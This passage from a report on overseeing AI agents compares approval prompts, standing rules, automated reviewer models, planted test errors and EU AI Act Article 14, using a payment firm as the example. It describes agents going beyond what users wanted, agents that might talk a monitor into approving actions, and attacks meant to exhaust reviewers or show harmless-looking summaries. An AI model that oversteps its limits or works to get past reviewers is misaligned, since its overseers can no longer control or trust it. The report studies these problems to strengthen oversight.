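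Reports from actual use support the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that user review was a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a user who approves the command to run a setup script also approves any code hidden in the script.

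### Testing the remedies

#### Showing the consequences

Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt. Each group judged 120 unsafe and 120 legitimate requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
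| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Reviewers who had more information clearly approved fewer unsafe requests. It is less certain that organising the information helps. After adjustment, the consequence summary reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Reviewers with either the summary or the log also wrongly approved 7 of the 30 requests in which the danger depended on a chain of steps.

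At 33 seconds each, 60 referrals would take one reviewer about half an hour. The firm could spare that time, but a reviewer who did as well as the volunteers would still approve about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The summary also depends on software to find the problem. In a separate test, the software detected 89.2% of violations, and a reviewer would see no warning about the rest.

#### Asking less often

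If reviewers have limited attention, asking them about every decision can be less safe than asking about only a few. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modelling how reviewers tire, but did not test it on people.

A rough calculation with the testers' refusal rates shows how referring fewer payments can stop more fraud. Suppose 6 of the payment firm's 600 payments an hour are fraudulent. If the firm refers all 600 and tired reviewers catch 5% of the frauds, they stop 0.3 an hour. If it refers only the 60 most suspicious payments, which include four of the frauds, and fresher reviewers catch 17%, they stop about 0.7. This improvement depends on the firm being able to pick out suspicious payments. If fraud were no more common among the 60 than among all 600, reviewers would stop only about 0.1 an hour.

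Cheng and Cheng suggest that if people repeatedly approve similar actions, the firm may be able to automate them. But repeated approval can also mean that people have stopped reading the requests. Before automating a kind of payment, the firm should have someone examine a sample of past approvals carefully.

Attackers may also try to exhaust reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Google DeepMind work on potential attacks designed to cause approval fatigue or to present harmless-looking summaries. A cap on each agent's referrals would help, provided the system refuses any payment whose referral would exceed the cap.

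People may pay more attention to a plan than to individual steps. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Users probably reject some plans because they prefer another approach, so the higher rate doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous plan. Later steps also still need checking after a plan is approved, because the agent may depart from the plan.

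#### Letting users write standing rules

Users could reduce the number of prompts by setting rules in advance. Yan had one group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. This cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the total time people spent, including setting the rules, was not reliably lower.

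The group also had the weakest protection. It blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve every action, and 14.5 points less than an automated reviewer. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them during the day. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through, participants approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

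The weakness was therefore mostly in the approvals, not in overly generous rules. A standing rule that only refers payments to a person probably won't help a payment firm. A fixed limit such as "never more than $2,000 to a new supplier" would block larger payments without asking anyone.

#### Letting software review first

In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model reviews risky actions before they run. If it blocks one, the agent tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks a person, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The reviewing model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

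This check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with 1,053 testers, while the testers blocked 13.6%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, only 6 more than the check alone. Adding a tired person to a good automated check may therefore achieve very little.

The software does worse on other tests. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the software detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, a rate that would block two or three ordinary actions an hour at the payment firm.

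In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that the automated check is better than constant prompts. However, Willison notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and asks for more independent confirmation. Willison doubts that any such check could catch an instruction to install a malicious package as part of a routine test, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

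Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Fewer interruptions save time but give people fewer chances to notice that a task has gone wrong. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves. That advice makes sense if such reviews are rare and unhurried, unlike those in Anthropic's experiment.

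#### Keeping reviewers alert

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. Missed errors can trigger a break, a change of task or retraining for the reviewer. The paper also recommends that nobody review work they benefit from.

Planted errors measure a reviewer's reliability directly, and a few can reveal a large decline. Suppose the firm plants five bad payments a day for each reviewer and investigates anyone who misses two or more that day. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors would be investigated on about 8% of days, compared with about 81% for a reviewer who catches only half. The gateway has to recognise the planted payments and block them even if the reviewer approves them.

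Breaks help less if reviewers start out as badly as the testers did. Even a break that fully restored their attention would return the refusal rate only to about 17%. The prompts, the number of requests and the automated checks would have to improve as well.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the people responsible must be able to:

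- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

Article 14 covers monitoring a system and deciding whether to use it, but doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as finding someone in a crowd from their face. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

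An approval button alone is therefore unlikely to be enough. A firm would struggle to argue that its reviewers oversee the system effectively if they approve nearly everything and miss most planted errors.

When Kaptein and colleagues wrote in March 2026, the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply that August. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Paying suppliers' invoices isn't on the list, so Article 14 probably wouldn't bind the payment firm unless it also used agents for something like screening job applicants.
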